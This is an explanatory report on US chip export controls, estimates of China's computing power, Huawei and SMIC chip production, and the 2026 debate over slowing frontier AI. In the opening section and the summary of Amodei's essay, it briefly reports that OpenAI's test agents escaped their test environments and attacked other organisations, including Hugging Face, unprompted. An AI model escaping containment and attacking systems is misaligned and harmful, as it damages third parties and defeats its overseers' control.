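# Export controls, the chip gap and China's response to an American slowdown in AI

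## What is the argument, and what do the export controls cover?

Export controls on AI are American and allied rules that require companies to get a licence, which is often refused, before supplying certain chips, chipmaking machines, memory or design software to China. Washington and its allies built up the main controls between 2019 and 2024. They target compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls are "not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about who gets to build advanced AI.

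In the autumn of 2026 the export controls became part of the argument over whether to slow AI development. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, and the heads of several American AI companies began to call for slower development of the most capable ("frontier") models. Opponents answered that China would keep going and overtake the United States. One reply is that China lacks the chips to do so.

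### The argument, premise by premise

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the fullest version of that reply. He argues that the United States has room to slow down because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

1. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, so a country with far less of it falls behind. The awkward fact here is that Chinese models trail American ones by only months although the gap in chips is much wider, and anyone who relies on this premise has to explain why.
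2. China has far less compute than the United States. Whether that is so, and by how much, depends on how one counts chips of very different quality.
3. The export controls keep China short of compute, and will do so for as long as the slowdown lasts. This fails if Chinese factories can make enough chips themselves, if enough compute reaches Chinese developers through smuggling, stockpiles or rented data centres, or if Washington relaxes the rules.
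4. So the United States can slow down and China will not overtake it. Even if everything above is true, the conclusion depends on how long the slowdown lasts, how big the lead is when it starts, and how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

The argument treats China only as a competitor to hold back and does not address how Beijing would interpret an America that slows its AI laboratories while still withholding chips. Beijing might conclude that the United States is not really restraining itself, or it might be willing to restrain its own AI development in exchange for relief from the controls. Either reaction would affect whether the policy makes anyone safer, though not whether China can overtake the United States.

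The need for compute is the least controversial part of the argument. Harithas says that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, and cites estimates that a single frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before a Senate committee, described access to advanced chips and the tools to make them as the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if the controls hold, so its statements aren't enough to settle the question.

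Harithas argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match an American training run. He thinks it probably can for now. He expects China's mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips to fall short only later, when competing requires millions of processors.

The controls are also only one cause of the shortage. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan attributed the compute shortage of Chinese laboratories to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The lack of capital helps the argument a little, because lifting the controls would not close the gap immediately. But it also means that a shortage is not by itself evidence that the controls are working.

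### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs an enormous number of simple multiplications at once. Training and running a model consist mostly of these multiplications. No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish.

A designer, such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China, first decides what circuits the chip will contain. Designers depend on specialised software that simulates the circuits and turns them into manufacturing instructions. American firms dominate the market for this software, and Harithas judges that Huawei has to start almost from scratch to replace it.

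Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's AI chips, and China's leading foundry is SMIC. The foundry coats a thin disc of silicon with a material that reacts to light and projects the circuit pattern onto it. This printing step is called lithography. Chemicals then remove the exposed or unexposed parts, and the foundry repeats the process for each layer. A finer pattern fits more switches into the same area and lets the chip do more arithmetic for each unit of electricity.

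The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), whose wavelength is about fourteen times longer, so a single exposure prints coarser lines. A foundry can still print finer lines with DUV by splitting one fine pattern into several coarse ones and printing them in turn on the same spot. SMIC surprised many experts in 2022 by using this method to make chips of the generation that the industry labels "7-nanometre". But every additional exposure takes up machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the foundry gets fewer good chips for its money.

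AI chips also need fast memory, because a processor that multiplies faster than its memory can deliver numbers sits idle much of the time. They therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor that send it data through thousands of connections at once. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have long dominated HBM production. Data centres then wire thousands of finished chips together to train a single model, and the speed of the links between chips can matter nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

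A government can interfere at almost any of these points. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, divides the American controls into those on chipmaking equipment and those on finished AI chips, and notes that hardly anyone in Washington contests the equipment controls. The dispute is over whether to sell China the chips. But the equipment controls may matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said a supplier can cut off rented computing power at once, but a developer that owns chips can keep training models on them, and a country with its own chip factories can keep making more.

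### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The controls began in 2019, when the first Trump administration and the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, a block that remains in place, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that favours caution about AI. In 2020 Washington barred foreign manufacturers from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. The rule rests on a claim of authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, which lets Washington bind companies in Taiwan and South Korea.

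The October 2022 rules applied to China as a whole and restricted sales of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Officials measured a chip's power by what is now known as total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The rules required a licence for chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

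Nvidia built the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, so it met only one of the two conditions and Nvidia could legally sell it to China. By Harithas's count, China acquired about 790,000 H800s and similar A800s before the rule changed. The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around this limit.

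In October 2023 Washington closed the gap. The new rule dropped the test of link speed and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that a designer could not escape by spreading the same power over several smaller chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on some chipmaking equipment in the same year. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip with plenty of fast memory, which Amodei considered unsuitable for training models but good for running them. (Washington later blocked the H20 and then let it through again.)

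A Chinese designer that could get a passable processor from SMIC could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with it until December 2024, when the United States banned the sale of HBM to China, along with further types of chipmaking equipment. None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting the banned chips in a data centre abroad. The Biden administration moved to limit that practice in January 2025 with its "diffusion rule", which the Trump administration withdrew in May. A new rule on remote access followed in November 2026.

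### What a slowdown would consist of

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, is the best-known version of the slowdown proposal. Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He called his remedy "pacing", which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building, but would take the time to make each model safe and to let outsiders check it.

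Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to verify that it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes the essay's increasingly ambitious options for these agreements, from a ban on particular dangerous uses, through joint testing for acute risks, to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thought a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to achieve, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

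The essay also argues that, unless China joins them, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. This summary comes from *The Race to What?* by Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race narrative. Amodei therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against smuggling and remote access. Beijing's commerce ministry called this a bid for "technological hegemony". According to Kumari, Amodei believes such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

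Amodei hopes that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but 80,000 Hours puts the current American lead over China at about six and a half months. A slowdown limited to that lead would last less than a year, so either the lead has to grow, which is what Amodei wants the controls to achieve, or China has to slow down too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the general idea into proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes pacing as safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the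 next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A 90-day wait probably sets the company back by less than 90 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. But the setback recurs with every new generation and grows as models do more of the research. The sequel keeps the earlier position on China, which is to seek cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the sequel asks Congress to pass three bills for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

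Other writers define a slowdown slightly differently. Parrack means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue to sell and deploy AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, separates limits on the inputs to research from rules that make companies hold finished models back for testing. It does not count such rules as pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the company. All of these definitions fall well short of a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders do want a ban on "superintelligent" AI. The case from the chip gap would have to be far stronger to support that, because any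 finite lead runs out if one side stops for good.

### The older case for controls as room for caution

The idea that export controls give more time for safety work predates the pacing debate. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls more important. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk then asked him how he could favour a policy so plainly meant to win a race after warning about racing for years.

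Amodei's argument starts with two evenly matched rivals. Each sees great economic and military value in the next model, and neither can risk letting the other have it first. Without very strong evidence of danger, it is rational for both to keep going. A law can bind all the companies in one country, but no such law binds the United States and China. He therefore called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, which is the standard objection to American safety legislation.

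His solution was for the United States to have a clear lead. If it were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. Going faster to gain that lead would use up the time for caution, but holding the other side back would not, so he thought the controls eased the trade-off. He was tentative and said the plan might prove futile. He also gave it a time limit, since he expected China to catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years and thought the years that mattered would fall between 2026 and 2030.

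The two-year lead was only an illustration, but the argument relied heavily on it. If the lead is six or seven months, the same six months of caution would use up nearly all of it. A lead over China also doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. They could take it as a reason to worry less about China and keep competing at full speed, which is presumably why the 2026 plan puts coordination among them before any deal with Beijing.

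*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, makes a more theoretical objection, drawing on a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four situations, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to exploit the opening. According to the column, this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not end it. This is a good criticism of the hope that China will slow down too, but Amodei's argument requires only that the laggard's sprint fall short, and the supply of chips plainly affects that.

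### The view that a slowdown hands China the lead

President Trump rejected the September essay within days. Leavy (2026), who sides with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins".

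The two camps agree on more than their exchange suggests. Amodei also thinks that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out, though he has been willing to sell China the somewhat older H200. They disagree about whether the United States can give up any of its lead to slow down AI development.

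Trump's slogan doesn't settle that question. If whoever wins AI wins, a narrower lead that lasts to the end is still a victory. The slogan rules out any slowdown only if nobody knows where the end is, or if the lead is too small or too uncertain to give up any of it safely. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, supplied the missing premise when he put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts". Bauschard would press both sides on what they are measuring, since a country can be ahead on tests of its best models and behind in using AI in factories or weapons. Still, Sacks's worry is serious, because an estimated six-month lead leaves little room for a deliberate delay if the estimate is wrong by three months.

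It is also a reason not to export the chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in office.

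## How large is the gap in computing power?

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3.5:1 to about 16:1. Most of the spread arises because some authors compare countries and others compare laboratories. The rest comes from uncertainty about how many chips China has.

### Counting China's chips

The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the AI chips that Chinese organisations have obtained through every known channel. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips' arithmetic speed relative to one Nvidia H100. Compute rented abroad accounts for about 1,026,000 of these, chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers for 904,000, legal imports for 460,000 and smuggled chips for 452,000.

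The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and their filings show roughly what they sold to China. Chinese designers also report some of their shipments. Nobody publishes figures for smuggling or rentals, so ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a plausible range, and a computer draws a random value from every range and tallies the result, repeating this many thousands of times. The middle result, or median, is the estimate. The ranges are judgements, and one news story can change them. After reports that executives of Supermicro, a server maker, had plotted to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, the median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

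A companion article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared their results only afterwards.

Without the rentals, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million, and other rough counts of the chips inside China are close to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up roughly a third of the Chinese total, which implies about 2 million at the end of 2025. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave a figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the same date. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, about the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the official figure would equal about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations,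 and half that if they counted 8-bit ones.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a much higher figure of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on its research. IFP and ChinaTalk agree that about a million of the total is rented compute, so they differ over the chips inside China, where IFP has twice as many. Timing may explain part of this, since ChinaTalk's tally of smuggled chips stops at the end of 2025. (IFP also has a figure of 2.8 million, but that is the compute it expects Chinese companies to rent abroad by the end of 2027.)

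### What an H100-equivalent measures

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of the conversion. Epoch AI estimates the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The chip speeds come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

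1. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak and a 910C performs 752 trillion. Dividing 752 by 989 gives 0.76, so one 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.
2. 105,000 chips at 0.76 each make 79,800 H100-equivalents.
3. A 910B performs 376 trillion operations per second, or 0.38 of an H100, so 8,000 of them add about 3,000.
4. The total is just under 83,000, close to the 81,000 in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres. The chip counts are rounded, which probably accounts for the difference.

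The result depends only on peak arithmetic speed, so it badly undervalues some chips. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million that China bought add up to 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20, with its fast memory, arguably better than an H100 at serving models to users.

By contrast, the unit probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, at least for training. The 910C's memory is nearly as fast as an H100's, at about 3,200 gigabytes per second against 3,300, but Nvidia's newer B200 reaches 8,000. The 910C's links to other chips are also slower, at 540 gigabytes per second against 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for the B200.

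Software is another part of the gap. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers described in 2025 as unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's own tests, the 910C achieved about 60 percent of an H100's performance, Blablová and Rahman report. At that rate, Horinger's 105,000 newer chips would be equivalent to about 63,000 H100s. The software may have improved since, and DeepSeek is now moving its code from CUDA to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

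### Why the ratios differ

Parrack compares each country as a whole, as does the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated each country's share of advanced AI chips as of 2024. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares the total operations per second on each side. IFP compares leading American laboratories with Chinese ones, and Parrack also gives a figure for a single laboratory on each side.

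| Who is compared | American advantage | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories, as groups | about 16 to 1 | IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 2026 |
| Countries | about 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten | late 2025 |
| Countries | about 9 to 1 | Parrack | October 2026 |
| Countries | about 7 to 1 (72 percent against 10) | Epoch AI | chips since 2022 |
| Countries | 5 to 1 (75 percent against 15) | AI Futures Project | 2024 |
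| One laboratory on each side | about 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | October 2026 |

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1, and part of that range depends on how rented chips are counted. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a processor in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is not included in China's 10 percent share. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. By Epoch AI's shares, the United States has about 14.4 million of them and China 2 million. Adding the roughly one million that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total lowers the ratio from about 7 to 1 to just under 5 to 1.

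Rentals cannot explain why IFP's figure is so much higher than the rest. ChinaTalk reports that IFP's 16 to 1 already counts the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and leaving it out would make the ratio larger still. The difference must come from comparing leading laboratories instead of whole countries. A country's total includes chips used by smaller companies and for work unrelated to AI. If the ratio is 9 to 1 between the countries and 16 to 1 between their leading laboratories, the American laboratories hold nearly twice as large a share of their country's chips as the Chinese ones do of theirs.

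People often omit this qualification when they repeat the number. 80,000 Hours, for example, describes it as the ratio between the United States and China. That can't be right if IFP's other numbers are correct. Sixteen times IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China would give the United States about 74 million, nearly four times the world total that ChinaTalk cites. That is hard to believe even after a year of very fast construction.

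Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, by contrast, implies a surprisingly well-equipped Chinese rival. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google held about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, a fifth of the American share. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, Google has 1.8 units, and a rival with 3.5 times less has about 0.5, or half of all the compute in China. If the American laboratory is more like OpenAI, with 5 to 10 percent of the world total, the rival still has between a sixth and a third of China's compute. DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world total, or about a fifteenth of China's compute. The 3.5 to 1 ratio therefore fits a contest with a giant company or a state-backed project much better than one with DeepSeek.

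The ratio of 3.5 to 1 between individual laboratories is also hard to reconcile with the ratio of 16 to 1 between the two groups. Both could hold only if there were four or five leading American laboratories for every Chinese one, and there are not that many, since Epoch AI's report on the finances of Chinese AI covers six leading firms. IFP and Parrack evidently credit a leading Chinese laboratory with very different amounts of compute.

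The gap could shrink if Beijing pooled its chips. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the Chinese government gathers two-thirds of the country's compute into one national effort, which then has 10 percent of the world total. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, so the American advantage is 5 to 1 between the countries but only 1.5 or 2 to 1 between the projects. If China pooled the same share under Parrack's national ratio, and an American company had a fifth of its country's compute, the advantage would be about 2.7 to 1.

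The right ratio depends on the question. To explain why today's Chinese models trail American ones, it makes sense to compare the laboratories as they are. For a slowdown, it is safer to assume a ratio of 3.5 to 1 or less, because American laboratories would be holding back when Beijing had most reason to pool its chips. National ratios matter more for deployment, meaning how many AI systems each country can run across its economy and armed forces.

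### Stocks and yearly additions

All these ratios compare the chips, old and new, that each side has built up over several years. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. The ratio for chips added in a single year can be quite different.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. This doesn't mean that China gets 25 times less new compute than the United States, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also gets compute from other domestic chip designers, imports, smuggling and rentals.

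IFP's projection covers all of those channels and has China's total rising from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, an increase of about 91 percent. If the United States starts with nine times China's computing power and doubles its stock over the same period, the ratio rises to 9.4 to 1. If its stock grows by only 50 percent from the same starting point, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. The United States therefore has to keep building very quickly to maintain the ratio, and a slowdown that discouraged investment in data centres would reduce the advantage that is supposed to make the slowdown safe.

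But over 40 percent of the Chinese growth in IFP's projection comes from rented compute, which rises from 1 million to 2.8 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has since tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. If rented compute stayed at 1 million, China's total would reach only 7 million, and a doubling of the American stock would push the ratio to nearly 12 to 1.

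### The largest single site

The gap is also wide if one counts the chips China can gather in one place, as Harithas would. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is the largest in the world.

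Epoch AI's analysts made the estimate from satellite images. According to Xataka, they counted and measured the cooling equipment, which shows how much heat the site can shed and therefore roughly how much electricity its computers can use. They then estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. As a check, they looked at the electrical substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, which can supply 230. Both figures fit a campus built for up to 286 megawatts of computing, of which Epoch AI thinks about 170 are in use.

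If 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7 percent of Colossus 2, then Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million, about two-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which is only 12 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity. A sister campus at Wuhu is due to reach about 151,000 in December 2027. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power, so a Chinese site has to be much larger to match an American one.

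But Horinger may not be the biggest site a Chinese company can use. Oracle runs a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. This cluster is ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty about rented compute. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because data takes time to travel between countries. This objection seems weak. During training, the chips in a data centre mostly exchange data with each other, so their distance from Beijing hardly matters. A reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

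### Uncertainty and interests

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for China's stock, but says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude. If the American stock is held at 14.4 million, the United States has between three and eight times as much computing power as China across that range.

ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, but that figure is also open to dispute. It includes about 237,000 A800s and H800s, while Harithas counts about 790,000. The difference of about half a million chips would add between 170,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of the two models, and even the lower number would put legal imports above the top of ChinaTalk's range.

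The people who publish these figures often have a stake in them. Parrack and Astral Codex Ten use a large gap to argue that the United States can afford caution. The AI Futures Project says it is most worried about losing control of AI and would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and its numbers support that position. The 16 to 1 ratio suggests that the controls are worth keeping, and the forecast for rented compute suggests that they have loopholes.

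Nvidia, by contrast, benefits if the gap looks small. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind, and he lobbied President Trump to let the company keep selling there. A small gap also suits companies that want less regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms have used the fear of falling behind China to seek government contracts and looser rules.

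Any of these estimates could still be right, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI at least explain their methods in enough detail for others to check. ChinaTalk wants a law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly because so much of its own total is guesswork. It asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

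## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, which are much faster, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even this output depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms bought before the controls cut off the supply, and that stock should run out this year. From 2027, the number of chips China can make will depend mostly on how quickly its own factories improve.

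### Printing the circuits

Chinese designers can't legally have TSMC make their advanced AI chips, so they rely on SMIC, which has no EUV machines. SMIC instead makes repeated exposures with DUV machines, so it finishes fewer wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many chips at once. The repeated exposures also lower the yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre chips was below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), cited reports of yields of only 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's AI chips, and put the yield for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 60 to 80 percent.

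The size of the chips probably explains much of the difference. A single defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon it lands on, so a bigger die is less likely to work. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate.

Each of Huawei's recent AI chips contains two processor dies. In the Ascend 910C, each die measures about 665 square millimetres, and on Epoch AI's yield curve 18 percent of them would work. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the figure to 35 percent. The smaller die is slower, but by this estimate SMIC gets about twice as much working silicon from every wafer, which explains why Huawei would accept it. The curve rests on an assumed yield for the phone chip.

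In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States and its allies had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, or 170 to 180 times after accounting for yields. SMIC has expanded since then. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

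It is hard to say whether SMIC has reached 5 nanometres, because such labels no longer measure anything on the chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres. *Escape Velocity*, a more bullish study by the consultancy Futurum, credits it with early 5-nanometre work. A better guide is the density of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

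SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, and TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense over that period. SMIC could go further with DUV lithography, but it would need even more exposures for every layer.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove this obstacle, but Epoch AI thinks one is unlikely until after 2030. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has acknowledged that Chinese chipmakers still depend on DUV, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Epoch AI's date is a judgement, and any forecast of Chinese output in the 2030s requires a similar one.

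### High-bandwidth memory

In 2026 Huawei is shorter of memory than of processors. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it could have as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 two-die chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. (Epoch AI now thinks Huawei finished far more, having obtained more foreign memory than SemiAnalysis assumed.)

HBM is hard to make because a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022. Only about a fifth of that output is usable, according to a Hindustan Times article that gives no source for the figure.

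If the figure is right, CXMT is wasting most of its HBM wafers, and raising the usable share from one fifth to three fifths would triple its output from the same number of wafers. CXMT is also adding wafers. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses in its own model, estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

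Until now Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese firms accumulated roughly 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks before the American ban took effect. An Ascend 910C needs 128 gigabytes, or eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips if nothing went wrong in assembly. Huawei used much of it in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the company to use the rest in 2026.

Huawei has also found a way to make some chips without HBM. When a model answers a question, it first reads the whole question in a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. In the next stage, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to fetch the model's contents from memory again for each piece.

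Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions for these two stages. The 950PR, for prefill, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT, for decode, uses the scarce HBM. This is a clever use of the memory China has, though a data centre full of 950PRs would be poor at writing long answers.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Nvidia's H200 is a useful comparison because the US government has approved its sale to China. The figures for Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI and the Czech article *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* (Lupa.cz). For chips not yet on sale, the figures are what Huawei has promised. Speed is in thousands of trillions of 8-bit operations per second, and bandwidth, the rate at which memory feeds the processor, is in terabytes per second.

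| Chip | Available | Speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | about 4 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | not given | 38.4 |

The best Chinese chip of 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950, is half as fast as Nvidia's H200 from 2024 and has slightly less memory bandwidth. The Ascend 960 should match the H200's speed and have twice its bandwidth, but Nvidia will have newer chips by then. Its Rubin chips already reach 22 terabytes per second. With 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's newer chips handle especially well, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire calculated almost the same number from Huawei's and Nvidia's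 2025 roadmaps.

McGuire also noticed that the 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces. He suspects, with good evidence, that few or none of the 910C's dies came from SMIC. The Institute for Progress reported in 2025 that investigators who took Huawei's AI chips apart found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in every known case. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

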